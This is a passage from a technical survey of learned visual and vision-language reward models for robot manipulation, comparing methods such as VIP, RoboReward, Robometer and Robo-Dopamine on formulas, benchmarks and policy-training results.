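What a learned reward ignores depends on what varies between the demonstration videos. Zakka and colleagues built a simulated sweeping task, seen from above, in which an agent pushes three pieces of debris into a zone. Four agents with different bodies, three sticks of different lengths and a two-armed gripper, each provided 1,000 demonstrations. The long stick swept all the debris at once, while the gripper took more than twice as long because it often moved one piece at a time. Body and pace differed from video to video, and only the progress of the debris was common to all of them.

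The reward is the distance to an average picture of success:

r(s) = −(1/κ) · ‖φ(s) − g‖²

Here φ is the trained encoder, the network that turns the current image s into an embedding. The goal g is the mean embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations. The constant κ, based on the average distance between the first frames and g, keeps the reward in a range that suits the learning algorithm. In the toy drawer example from the start, the squared distance from the closed drawer to the goal is 25. With κ = 25, the reward is −1 for the closed drawer, −0.2 for the half-open one and 0 for the open one. The formula doesn't depend on time, so the robot can work at its own speed.

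The researchers trained the encoder on three of the bodies, then used its reward to train a policy for the fourth. This reward worked better than the other learned rewards they tried, including a one-camera version of the time-contrastive method. All the policies ran in simulation because the pandemic prevented the planned training on a real robot.

Later researchers identified two weaknesses, one of which is sensitivity to appearance. Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022) found in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos* that the reward became much worse at tracking progress when the demonstrations looked different from the robot's own scene. They kept the cycle-consistency loss and the distance to the mean goal but changed the encoder's input. A standard object detector draws a box around each object, and the encoder receives only the positions of the boxes and the distances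 between them, without texture or color.

The other weakness is that the method depends on good demonstrations. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), who studied rewards learned from a mix of good and bad videos, point out that g is a reliable goal only if every video ends in success. In the toy drawer example, if one video in four ends with the drawer still closed, the mean goal moves from (4, 3, 1) to (3, 2.25, 1). The open drawer is then 1.25 from the goal and the half-open drawer only 1.03, so leaving the drawer half open earns more reward than opening it fully. Failed videos can also disrupt the alignment, because they may lack steps that the successful ones share.

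Mattson and colleagues had people rate or compare the demonstrations and used those judgments to train the embedding. This often helped, but the resulting rewards worked less well than those learned from good demonstrations alone. Using only successes is also risky, because the encoder never trains on the kinds of failure that a policy produces while practicing.

### Videos of people doing other things

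All of these rewards need videos of the task itself. A more ambitious approach is to train one embedding on a large collection of videos of people doing many different things, freeze it, and define each new task with a single goal image. Three methods from 2022 and 2023 did this without training on any robot data.

| Method | Training videos | How the user gives the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HOLD (2022) | 220,847 short clips of people handling objects, from Something-Something v2 | Image |
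| VIP (2022) | Part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video of daily life | Image |
| LIV (2023) | 90,000 first-person clips from kitchens, with captions, from EpicKitchen | Image or sentence |

None of the three has a dedicated mechanism for ignoring the camera angle or the demonstrator's body. The hope is that thousands of different people, rooms and objects will make such details useless for predicting progress, so a robot's gripper will be one more variation.

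HOLD, by Alakuijala and colleagues, has two versions. One predicts how many time steps separate two frames. The other learns an embedding with the one-camera form of the time-contrastive rule, which pulls together frames within 0.2 seconds of each other and pushes apart more distant ones. Predicting time directly has an advantage because some changes take longer in one direction than the other, while embedding distance is the same both ways. Standing a cup up, for example, takes longer than knocking it over. Even so, the embedding version trained better policies on a simulated pushing task.

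VIP comes from *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* by Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022). It treats every clip as a successful attempt to reach its own last frame. If each step before the goal carries a penalty of 1, the best total reward a frame can lead to is minus the discounted number of steps remaining. VIP trains the embedding so that the distance from a frame to the last frame approximates that count. One part of the loss pulls the first and last frames of a clip together. Another part penalizes neighboring frames whose distances to the goal don't fit the count, which spreads out the frames in between in order. The resulting distance falls smoothly as the video advances. Earlier embeddings produced more bumps, where a robot making real progress would lose reward.

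VIP also changed the reward formula. The robot earns the amount by which its last action reduced the distance to the goal image:

R = ‖φ(oₜ) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(oₜ₊₁) − φ(g)‖

Here oₜ and oₜ₊₁ are the camera images before and after the action, and g is now the goal image itself. In the toy example, moving the drawer from closed to half open earns 5.00 − 2.24 = 2.76, and opening it fully earns another 2.24. The dense reward based on the drawer's measured opening works the same way.

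Ma and colleagues justify the formula with the shaping theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. The change in distance equals the plain distance reward, scaled by 1 − γ, plus a potential-based term whose potential is minus the distance. Both rewards therefore have the same best policy, but that policy solves the task only if the plain distance describes the task correctly.

Alakuijala and colleagues compared the two forms for HOLD and found that basing the reward on the distance itself at every step worked clearly better than basing it on the change in distance, possibly because the change is noisier. The distance also had a more basic problem, because a pushing policy trained on it alone matched the arm's position in the goal image and ignored the puck.

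VIP's strongest evidence comes from four tabletop tasks on a real Franka arm, including towel folding, which would be awkward to reward with a hand-written formula. Ma and colleagues collected about 20 demonstrations of each task and trained policies on them in two ways. The first was ordinary behavior cloning with the VIP embedding as input. The second also weighted each demonstrated action in proportion to the exponential of its VIP reward, so that the actions that made the most progress counted most.

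| Task | Behavior cloning | Cloning weighted by VIP reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close a drawer | 50% | 100% |
| Push a bottle | 50% | 90% |
| Place a melon | 10% | 60% |
| Fold a towel | 20% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 10 attempts, but the weighted policy did better on all four tasks. When the researchers trained the VIP embedding from scratch on the 20 demonstrations alone, the policies scored 0% on every task, and the robot's safety check nearly always stopped them. The policies' success therefore came mostly from pretraining the embedding on the large collection of human video.

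However, this was an easy test for a reward. The policies learned from recordings of competent people, without any trial and error of their own, so they had no opportunity to find images that the embedding scores too highly.

LIV adds language. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) started from CLIP, a network already trained to match photographs with captions, and trained it on the kitchen videos with two losses at once. VIP's loss puts the frames of a clip in order, and CLIP's loss places the last frame close to its caption and far from other captions. If a video consists of one image repeated and the goal is a caption, VIP's loss reduces to CLIP's, up to a constant. This training lets LIV score an image against a written instruction, as in the *CriticHack* experiments.

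### What recent systems have kept

These constructions are several years old, and researchers no longer use most of them in their original form, though many of the ideas are still in use.

The most durable argument is that the order of a video's frames labels progress without human annotation. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to take any two frames u and v from a successful video of T frames and predict (v − u)/(T − 1). For frames 11 and 31 of a 101-frame video, the correct prediction is 0.2, and in the reverse order it is −0.2. The reversed pairs act as examples of going backward, even though every video shows a success. When the robot practices, the reward for each action is the network's prediction for the images before and after it.

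Like VIP, this method rewards each bit of progress, but it needs no goal image or embedding distance. Liu and colleagues say that VIP's loss has no lower bound and was hard to optimize reliably. They train on 100 videos per task, or on one robot video plus 20 videos of people.

Their method has trouble with motions that retrace themselves. If a hand reaches toward a drawer and later withdraws along the same path, a frame from the reach can look identical to one from the withdrawal, even though four steps remain in the first case and one in the second. A network that is given only one frame at a time will predict the average, 2.5 steps. The researchers suggest giving it several past frames instead.

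*GORDON* (Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues, 2026) reuses more of the older designs. It keeps XIRL's cycle-consistency loss and mean goal embedding, and bases the reward on the negative distance to that goal. Like Kumar and colleagues' method, it represents the scene as a set of detected objects, but it also gives the robot a weight of zero and extra weight to any object that has moved. The zero weight removes the arm from the calculation, whereas diverse videos only encourage a network to overlook it.

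*GORDON* also revives the automatic splitting of 2016. It cuts each demonstration video where the learned reward rises suddenly, then trains a separate reward and policy for each piece, so the number of steps comes from the data instead of from a person. The idea of steps also appears in SARM2, a June 2026 reward model cited in *Large Reward Models* (2026), whose title describes it as "stage aware".

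Pre-trained image features also remain common, with newer networks in place of Inception. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) combines features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network, with an embedding of a written goal. It learns a score that ranks situations in the same order as a ground-truth reward, so demonstrations alone are not enough to train it. *Dream2Reward* (2026) learns only from successful demonstrations and keeps its visual encoder frozen. It predicts how the scene should change if the task is going well and rewards the robot when the actual change matches this prediction in direction and size.

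Neither *TimeRewarder* nor *GORDON* requires a second synchronized camera or a demonstration that the robot must follow frame by frame.

However, both add a separate signal for success. Protopapa and colleagues found that several situations can have embeddings close to the goal's without meeting the task's requirements, especially in long tasks. They train a small classifier on the final frames of the demonstrations and give a bonus only when it predicts with high confidence that the task is complete. Liu and colleagues add a reward for verified success to their progress score, and suggest that a person or a vision-language model could supply it.

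## The case for general vision-language reward models

A hand-written formula needs someone to measure the drawer, and an embedding-distance reward needs videos or a goal image of it. A general vision-language reward model needs only a video of the attempt and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer". *RoboReward* argues that a model that reasons well enough about the physical world could replace both hand-written formulas and human judges. Models trained on internet images and text already recognize drawers, mugs and towels, so one of them only has to be trained once to judge robot attempts. The instruction also specifies which drawer to open, which demonstrations alone may leave unclear.

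The main obstacle to general reward models is a shortage of recorded failures. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot recordings from many laboratories, consists almost entirely of successful demonstrations. In these videos, later frames are always closer to completion, so a model can fit them by estimating how much time has passed. It may then give a high score to any attempt that goes on long enough. Much of the work on these models has tried to avoid this problem.

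### Turning successes into failures

*RoboReward*, from Stanford and Berkeley, turned videos of successful tasks into examples of failure and partial success by changing the instruction. A video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot on the stove fully succeeds at that task. For "place pepper in the shelf" it shows partial progress, because the robot moved the pepper, and for "clean the pot on the stove" it shows none. A vision-language model describes each video in detail, a language model proposes instructions that the video would fail or only partly satisfy, and an automatic check discards labels that don't fit. The researchers also cut successful videos short at early, middle and late points and kept the original instruction.

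Each example carries a grade for the state at the end of the video:

- 1 means no relevant change.
- 2 means a small but insufficient change.
- 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement or several requirements.
- 4 means that one minor requirement is missing.
- 5 means that the final state meets every requirement.

The team preferred progress scores to pass/fail labels because policies in simulation learned faster when the learned reward measured progress. They added real failures from RoboArena, a program in which people score robot attempts, and fine-tuned the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL on 45,072 examples.

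Their benchmark has 2,831 further examples from 14 types of robot, with task descriptions that do not appear in the training set. One person checked each example and discarded it if the grade didn't match the video. A model's error is the average distance between its predicted grade and the label, so predicting 4 when the label is 5 is an error of 1. If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an error of 1.2.

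| Rank of 22 | Model | Error, all sources | Error, RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

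The other 14 models had errors between 0.887 and 1.485. The newest model in the comparison dates from December 2025.

The overall error gives equal weight to 23 data sources. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 examples but counts for only about 4% of the average. The other sources contain successes and failures that the team manufactured from those successes. Training the 4B model without the manufactured failures raised its overall error from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena, where the failures are natural, was 0.797, slightly better than the full model's 0.806. The manufactured failures therefore helped a great deal on other manufactured failures but did not help on natural ones, though RoboArena uses only one robot platform and also supplied training data.

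The human check is also limited because the annotator saw the proposed grade with GPT-5 mini's explanation of why it was right, which makes it easier to agree. GPT-5 mini had also done the automatic check on generated labels, which may have helped it rank second, ahead of the larger GPT-5.

Accuracy varied widely from one source to another. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.394 on videos of a two-armed robot. On a set of household tasks such as making coffee, its error was 1.200, compared with 0.100 for Gemini 3 Flash. A user with a new robot can't tell from the overall ranking which model will score it most accurately.

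### Ranking one attempt above another

It's much easier to say that a successful attempt at a task was better than a failed one than to say how much progress the failed attempt had made at each moment, especially if the robot picks up a marker, drops it and tries again. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used such comparisons to train a 4-billion-parameter model on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot and from people, including many ungraded failures.

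The progress loss applies mainly to successful demonstrations. Frame t of a video with T frames has the target t/T, so the fourth of eight frames should score 0.5. The model predicts a probability for each of ten bins between 0 and 1. If the target lies three tenths of the way from one bin's center to the next, the correct distribution puts 70% on the nearer bin and 30% on the other. The loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted and correct distributions, which is lowest when they match. When the model is used, its score is the average of the bin centers, weighted by the predicted probabilities.

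For the preference loss, the model takes two videos and one instruction and estimates which video satisfies the instruction better. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct video. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.1 gives 2.30. A third loss trains the model to predict, at each frame, whether the task is complete. The total loss is the sum of the three.

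They built the pairs in three ways, none of which required new human labels:

- **Different outcomes:** a successful attempt and a worse attempt at the same instruction.
- **Different tasks:** two videos with different instructions, one of which the model has to match. The mismatched video also has a progress target of 0 throughout.
- **Rewinding:** a successful video and a copy that runs forward and then partly backward, as if the robot had undone its work.

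Every video in a pair has eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

Liang and colleagues tested the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions. They measured how closely its score follows time in successful videos and how well its final scores rank failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task. They computed the ranking measure as the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

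| Training | Follows time in successes | Ranks attempts by quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress loss only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With preference loss, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With preference loss and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The time measure barely changed while the ranking score doubled. A reward model can therefore track successful videos almost perfectly and still be poor at telling success from failure, which a learning robot needs it to do. On the same recordings, RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47 for ranking. Liang and colleagues also trained Robometer's recipe on RoboReward's data and reached 0.55, so only part of Robometer's lead came from having more recordings. They report Robometer's final ranking score as 0.64 in one place and 0.66 in another, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.

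### Progress in steps

Elapsed time is a crude measure of progress, even in successful attempts. If gripping a plug takes two seconds and lining it up takes ten, a time-based label puts the robot at one sixth of the task once it holds the plug. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) had people mark the key moments that separate the steps in each video, then gave every step an equal share of the progress. Holding the plug therefore counts as half of this two-step task. Their dataset covers 3,400 hours of robots and people at work.

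The model takes images of the start, the goal, an earlier moment and a later moment, and predicts a "hop" between the last two. If the robot advanced, the hop is the share of the remaining distance it covered; if it slipped back, the hop is the negative of the share of earlier progress it lost. Moving from 0.5 to 0.75 progress is a hop of 0.5, and slipping from 0.5 to 0.25 is a hop of −0.5. A hop can't cover more than the remaining distance or lose more than the earlier progress, so the running progress estimate stays between 0 and 1.

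Small errors still add up over a long attempt, so the model also makes two direct estimates of progress, one from the start image and one from the goal image. The final score is the average of all three estimates. For example, estimates of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.66 give a score of 0.61.

Tan and colleagues collected 180 real attempts at stacking blocks, folding a T-shirt and clearing a desk, divided equally among successes, partial successes and failures. Their model sorted 92.8% of them correctly with several cameras and 83.9% with one. GPT-5 also sorted 83.9% correctly. Their model therefore did better than GPT-5 only when it had the extra viewpoints, which help when the robot's hand hides the object.

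This system is less general than the ideal of a reward model that needs only a single sentence describing the task. It needs a goal image, and the team fine-tuned it on one human demonstration for each new task. Without fine-tuning, the model sometimes rewarded bad actions and penalized good ones.

The team adds the progress score to the reward as a potential, the form that the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell covers. However, the same model also supplies the success reward, which is 1 when the model estimates progress of at least 0.95. The theorem doesn't prevent a policy from getting this reward for a failed attempt that the model scores at 0.95 or higher.

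### The probability of one word

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, skip the training altogether. An earlier method, GVL, shuffles the frames of a video and asks a vision-language model to write down a completion percentage for each. This works with some commercial models and fails with open ones. Chen, Harrison and colleagues suspected that the open models follow the video well enough but are bad at writing numbers. So they show the model the video so far, state that it completes the task, ask whether the statement is true, and read off the probability that the next word is "True". The reward is the logarithm of that probability:

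r = log p("True" | video so far, instruction)

A probability of 1% gives a reward of −4.6, 50% gives −0.7 and 90% gives −0.1, so the reward rises toward 0 as evidence of completion builds up. The team chose "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed attempts. Using the probability of the whole instruction worked less well, and they suspect this is because the model assigns a high probability to the word "apple" whenever an apple is in view, whether or not the robot has peeled it.

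On recordings of 113 real tasks, this reward had a rank correlation of 0.94 with time using Qwen3-VL 8B. GVL scored 0.32 with the same model, and Robometer scored 0.86. The reward also depends on the instruction. It averaged −1.68 with the correct instruction, equivalent to a probability of about 19%, and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, or about 0.6%. Instructions from other tasks are a fairly easy test, though, compared with telling the middle drawer from the upper one.

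The method is sensitive to the model and the wording around the question. With Gemini 2.5 Pro it did worse than GVL, possibly because Google's interface requires the question to be in a chat format, a format that also worsened results with the open models.

Liang and colleagues obtained much worse results for the same method. On their own recordings, also with Qwen3-VL 8B, its score had a correlation of only 0.40 with time and 0.13 with the quality ranking of attempts. The two teams used different videos and different kinds of correlation. The TOPReward team's rank correlation considers only the order of the scores, while Liang and colleagues' version also penalizes a score that stays low and then jumps, as a log-probability may. Each team found that its own method performed better, so a third party's comparison is stronger evidence than either team's.

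### Three kinds of answer

*Large Reward Models* provides one such comparison, of policies trained in simulation, though its authors also had a model of their own in the contest. That model is really three, each fine-tuned separately from Qwen3-VL 8B:

- The contrastive model compares the current frame with an earlier one and gives +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away.
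- The progress model rates a frame from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
- The completion model gives 1 if the task is finished and 0 otherwise.

The researchers took 11 evenly spaced frames from each video in 24 data sources and labeled them by time alone, treating later frames as closer to the goal.

Training improved accuracy modestly. The progress model came within 0.2 of the label on 50.6% of frames, up from 42.0%, and the completion model was right 69.4% of the time, up from 69.2%. Both models were scored against labels derived from time, which may be wrong when a robot pauses or repeats a step.

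The researchers found that a progress score took about 0.36 seconds on a workstation GPU, while a contrastive score took about 7 seconds because that model writes out its reasoning first. They therefore computed one score every ten steps and reused it in between. At that rate, computing progress scores for the 51 billion steps of practice behind the 20-part assembly policy would take about 500,000 GPU-hours, although processing many images at once would reduce this. Scoring time hardly matters on a real robot, which may make only a few hundred attempts. Real robots also lack the simulator state that a reward formula would use, so the case for general reward models is strongest there.

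### What the models get wrong

Some errors occur because the model reports events that never happened. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks to the attempt that left a drawer shut. When *RoboReward* asked for a description of the video, the model described the gripper closing on the handle and pulling. It had correctly identified the box, the handle and the cans in the background, but seems to have assumed the usual ending. It also gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the robot was still holding a toy monkey above the towel.

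Near-misses are a common problem for these models. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often classed partial successes as successes. Liang and colleagues report that RoboReward kept its progress score high after a robot dropped a marker, and that it often gave the maximum score to attempts on the wrong object. Robometer did better in both cases in their tests, but wrong-object failures also appeared under Robometer in later experiments.

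Other errors come from the limits of what a camera can record. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a weak grip looks like a firm one until the object falls. Robometer averaged 0.81 in their test of failure detection on 100 real attempts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.58 on folding a towel. Tan and colleagues warn that as a policy practices, it will reach situations outside any training set, where the reward model may give falsely high scores.

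### Scoring recorded data instead of new attempts

How much these errors matter depends on how the score is used. In reinforcement learning, the policy is trained to maximize the score as its reward, so an error that affects 1% of attempts at first can come to affect most of them. The alternative, which Ma and colleagues tried with VIP, is to score existing recordings and use the scores to weight them in behavior cloning.

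Suppose 10 of 1,000 recorded attempts are false positives. If the rule gives those ten twice the normal weight, their share of the training weight rises from 1% to about 2%. It can't rise further, because the set of recordings is fixed and the policy can't add more false positives. The policy also keeps imitating what a person or robot actually did, which limits how strange its behavior can become. But it can't discover a better method than any in the recordings.

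*SARM* (Chen, Yu et al., 2026) shows how much a learned reward can achieve on T-shirt folding, a task that is hard to reward any other way. Its reward model is specific to the task, but it solves a problem that general models share. Some people need several attempts to flatten the shirt, so labels based on time gave the same flat shirt progress values anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. *SARM* instead has people mark the stages in each video and gives each stage a fixed share of the progress, equal to the average share of time it took. If grabbing takes 10% of the time on average, flattening 50% and folding 40%, a robot halfway through folding scores 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.8, however long the flattening took.

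Reward-aligned behavior cloning measures how much the score rises over each short burst of recorded movement. If the score falls, the burst gets a weight of 0, so it is excluded from training. If the score rises by more than a set threshold, the weight is 1. Otherwise, the weight increases linearly from 0 at two standard deviations below the average gain to 1 at two above it. For example, with an average gain of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01, a gain of 0.03 gets a weight of 0.75.

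The team had 200 hours of demonstrations of uneven quality. They fine-tuned the same policy, Physical Intelligence's π0, in four ways and gave each version 12 attempts per task.

| Training data | Folding a flattened shirt | Folding a crumpled shirt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 200 hours, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only the 20 hours of demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
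| All 200 hours, weighted by an older reward model, ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All 200 hours, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

ReWiND's scores were less accurate and its weights helped less, but those weights still did better than equal weights. Twelve attempts is a small sample, but the difference between 0 and 8 is large enough to be meaningful.

The same idea works with a general model. Chen, Harrison and colleagues weighted each step of 50 demonstrations per task by the exponential of 0.2 times the rise in their reward, with a limit of 2. A rise of 2 gives a weight of 1.5 and a fall of 2 gives 0.67, so no step is dropped. Policies trained this way did better than plain behavior cloning on all six real-arm tasks. On picking up a cube, for example, they scored 10 out of 10, against 7 for behavior cloning.

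Physical Intelligence takes a related approach in RECAP, the method behind its π*0.6 policy (2025). People mark each recorded attempt as a success or failure, and a network learns from these marks to estimate how far any moment is from successful completion. The training program labels an action as good if it moved the robot ahead of that estimate by a sufficient margin, and as bad otherwise. The policy trains on all the recordings with the label as an extra input. When deployed, it always receives the "good" label, so that it doesn't copy the bad attempts in its training data. But the method still needs a person to judge each outcome, which general reward models are meant to avoid.

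The quality of the score still matters when it is used for weighting. *Large Reward Models* recorded 60 attempts per task by a partly trained policy, scored them, duplicated the best, trimmed others to end shortly after their highest score, and discarded the worst. It did this once with its own progress model and once with a Qwen3-VL that had not been trained to score progress.

| Task | Starting policy | Data chosen by untrained Qwen3-VL | Data chosen by their model |
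| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Tissue out of a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

Each figure comes from 60 attempts. Using the untrained scorer lowered performance on two of the four tasks, and the resulting drawer policy succeeded less than half as often as the starting policy. Unlike the T-shirt demonstrations, these recordings came from a robot that failed more often than it succeeded, so choosing the wrong recordings meant training the policy to copy failures.

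Repeating the process also brings back some of the pressure to exploit the reward model's errors. If the improved policy records the next batch and the same model scores it, any error that the first round favored will be more common in the second. Limiting each recording's weight slows the spread of these errors but doesn't stop it unless a person or a sensor checks the outcomes between rounds.

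## Which reward trains better policies

The direct way to judge a learned reward is to train one policy on it and another on a hand-engineered, sparse or ground-truth reward, then count how often each completes the task. Researchers have run such comparisons since 2016. Learned visual rewards usually beat sparse ones, mainly because the policy needs less practice. They clearly beat dense hand-written rewards on some tasks and fail completely on others. They do somewhat worse than rewards from a person or a simulator that judges every attempt correctly.

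Most of these experiments supplemented the learned reward with a true success signal or a policy that could already do the task some of the time. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the learned reward.

| Task | Learned reward | Compared with | Success | Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open a door (real) | Classifiers trained on 11 videos | Motion sensor in the handle | Consistent with both | 110 attempts each |
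| Push a puck (simulated) | HOLD plus sparse reward | Sparse reward alone | Same level reached | 800 vs 8,000 attempts |
| Open a drawer (simulated) | HOLD plus sparse reward | Sparse reward alone | Sparse reward never caught up | 750 vs over 13,750 attempts |
| Move a toy monkey (real) | RoboReward 8B | A person's verdict | 50% vs 75% | 6,000 steps each |
| Open a drawer (real) | RoboReward 8B | A person's verdict | 80% vs 90% | 6,000 steps each |
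| Put a bowl on a table (real) | Robometer | RoboReward 4B | 85% vs 55% | 10,000 steps |
| Ten simulated tasks | Robo-Dopamine | Sparse reward | 81.0% vs 79.9% | 395 vs 560 attempts |
| Eight real tasks | Robo-Dopamine | Sparse reward, different algorithm | 95.2% vs 68.0% | 150 vs 183 attempts |

### A camera against a door sensor

In the 2016 trial, Sermanet and colleagues had a seven-jointed arm open a door whose position or angle differed from the one in its demonstration. A person had first guided the arm through the motion, and the researchers made sure this motion still worked about 10% of the time. In each of 11 rounds, the arm made 10 attempts with random variations, and the algorithm shifted the motion toward the attempts that earned the most reward.

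The arm learned to open the door consistently with either reward. It learned at least as fast with the camera-based reward as with the sensor-based one, even when the training videos for the camera-based reward showed only people or other doors. The controller also had less information in the camera version, without the sensor readings it received in the sensor version.

The head start made this a fairly easy test. At a 10% success rate, the first ten attempts have a 65% chance of including at least one success, so the reward mostly had to pick out good attempts and did not have to guide the arm to the handle from scratch. The policy was also a single motion with small corrections, so it had few ways to produce images unlike those in the training videos.

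### Against a sparse reward

Zakka and colleagues compared XIRL's reward, which is based on distance to the mean goal embedding, with the environment's sparse reward on a simulated pushing task called State Pusher. They trained one encoder on videos of people and another on five simulated demonstrations. Learning was more efficient with XIRL's reward than with the sparse reward. However, the policy received the coordinates of the puck and the gripper directly, so only the reward was computed from images.

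A drawer example from the same work suggests where the advantage comes from. In one failed attempt, the arm collided with the drawer instead of opening it. The environment's reward stayed at zero, while XIRL gave partial credit for moving toward the drawer. A policy that has never succeeded can learn from that credit, but it can also learn to collect the credit without completing the task.

Alakuijala and colleagues added the score from HOLD, which learned distances from clips of people handling objects, to a sparse reward of 1 for success. They scaled the score so that the penalty at the starting image was about a third of a point. On the pushing task, the policy reached its final level after 80,000 steps with the combined reward and 800,000 with the sparse reward alone. On the drawer task, the combined reward needed 150,000 steps, and the policy trained on the sparse reward alone had not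 caught up after 2.75 million. The claimed speedups of 10 times and at least 18 times come from these figures.

Part of the drawer result came from extra information. With a single goal image, the policy got stuck matching the arm's final position, so the researchers had to split the task in two and supply a second image, of the gripper inserted in the handle. The sparse reward had no equivalent help.

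Almost any dense reward would have produced some of the gain on the pushing task. With HOLD's learned distance replaced by a pixel-by-pixel difference from the goal image, the policy still learned to push faster than with the sparse reward alone, but it needed many more attempts than with HOLD and did not learn the drawer task reliably. The learned distance therefore helped, but a sparse reward is a weak baseline on tasks where a random policy rarely succeeds.

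On the easier tasks of closing a drawer, pushing a cup and turning a faucet, Alakuijala and colleagues found that both versions of HOLD did better than the sparse reward. However, an oracle reward computed from the true positions of the robot and the objects was only slightly faster than the sparse reward. The learning algorithm was therefore the main limit on speed, and no reward could have shown a large advantage.

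Liang and colleagues found a similar speedup on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated tasks with written instructions. Policies rewarded by a version of Robometer trained only on other LIBERO tasks learned two new tasks with a quarter to half as much practice as policies given a sparse reward. They chose these tasks because policies trained with the sparse reward eventually solve them almost perfectly. This makes speed easy to compare but excludes tasks that policies can learn with only one of the two rewards.

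### Against a person's verdict

On a real robot, the natural standard is a person who watches each attempt and says whether it worked. *RoboReward* used this standard for two tasks on a small WidowX arm, starting from a policy pretrained on demonstrations. That policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of attempts and opened a drawer in 10%. The person gave 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, while RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 graded each attempt from 1 to 5.

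After 6,000 steps, or at least 86 attempts, the policy trained on the person's verdicts succeeded 75% of the time with the monkey and 90% with the drawer. Training on RoboReward's grades led to success rates of 50% and 80%, and training on Gemini's led to 10% and 45%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. On the monkey task, the five-success gap between the person and RoboReward would arise about one time in five between equally good policies. The eight-success gap between RoboReward and Gemini is much harder to attribute to chance.

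The same paper reports a simulated experiment comparing three kinds of learned reward. The researchers trained a vision-language model on episodes from the Robomimic benchmark, using the simulator's reward to label them in one of three ways: success or failure, progress from 0 to 1, or progress in five grades. On three tasks, policies trained on either kind of learned progress did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal. Policies trained on the learned success label did much worse, probably because a mistake in a yes-or-no label reverses the entire reward, while a grade that is off by one is still roughly correct.

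Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on a different robot, again starting from a pretrained policy. On the task of putting a bowl on a table, the policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within about 45 minutes of practice. With RoboReward's 4-billion-parameter model, the same policy reached 55%. RoboReward gave top scores when the robot handled the wrong object, which ended attempts early and reinforced the mistake. On the task of putting corn in a pot and then covering it with the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

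These gains are large, but they come from comparing two learned rewards. No policy in that comparison was trained on a person's judgments, so the results don't show how far 85% is from what a correct reward would have achieved.

In a separate test, the team trained policies for two tasks entirely from recordings of expert and poor demonstrations. Policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 times as often as those trained with the better of two alternatives, RoboReward and a sparse reward. RoboReward did about as well as the sparse reward because its five grades gave less guidance and it often scored poor attempts highly.

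### The 95% result

Robo-Dopamine reports that success rose from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, or one hour on a real robot. Tan and colleagues averaged the success rate over eight tasks, including inserting parts, completing a circuit and folding. Behavior cloning from 50 demonstrations reached 9.8% on the same tasks.

In the results table, 150 is the number of attempts the method needed to reach 80% of its own final success rate. Its final rate was 95.2%, so 80% of that is 76%. The sparse baseline needed 183 attempts to reach 80% of its final rate of 68.0%, which is 54%. This measure makes the two methods look closer in speed than they were, and 150 attempts may not have been enough to reach the full 95%.

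The real-robot comparison also varied the learning algorithm. Robo-Dopamine used Cal-QL and the sparse baseline used ConRFT, so it is unclear how much of the 27-point gap comes from the reward. In simulation, the gap in final success was only 1.1 points, although the policy trained with the sparse reward needed about 40% more attempts to approach its final level.

In a more informative experiment, Tan and colleagues kept the reward model and changed only how the algorithm used it. Their full method succeeded 85.0% of the time on three real tasks. When they stopped using the progress score as a potential, success fell to 41.3%, and the policies reached a state that looked good enough and stayed there.

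The cause is a small difference in the formula. The potential-based version pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each step, where Φ is the estimated progress. The obvious alternative pays the plain change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). With discounting, those plain changes add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · [Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

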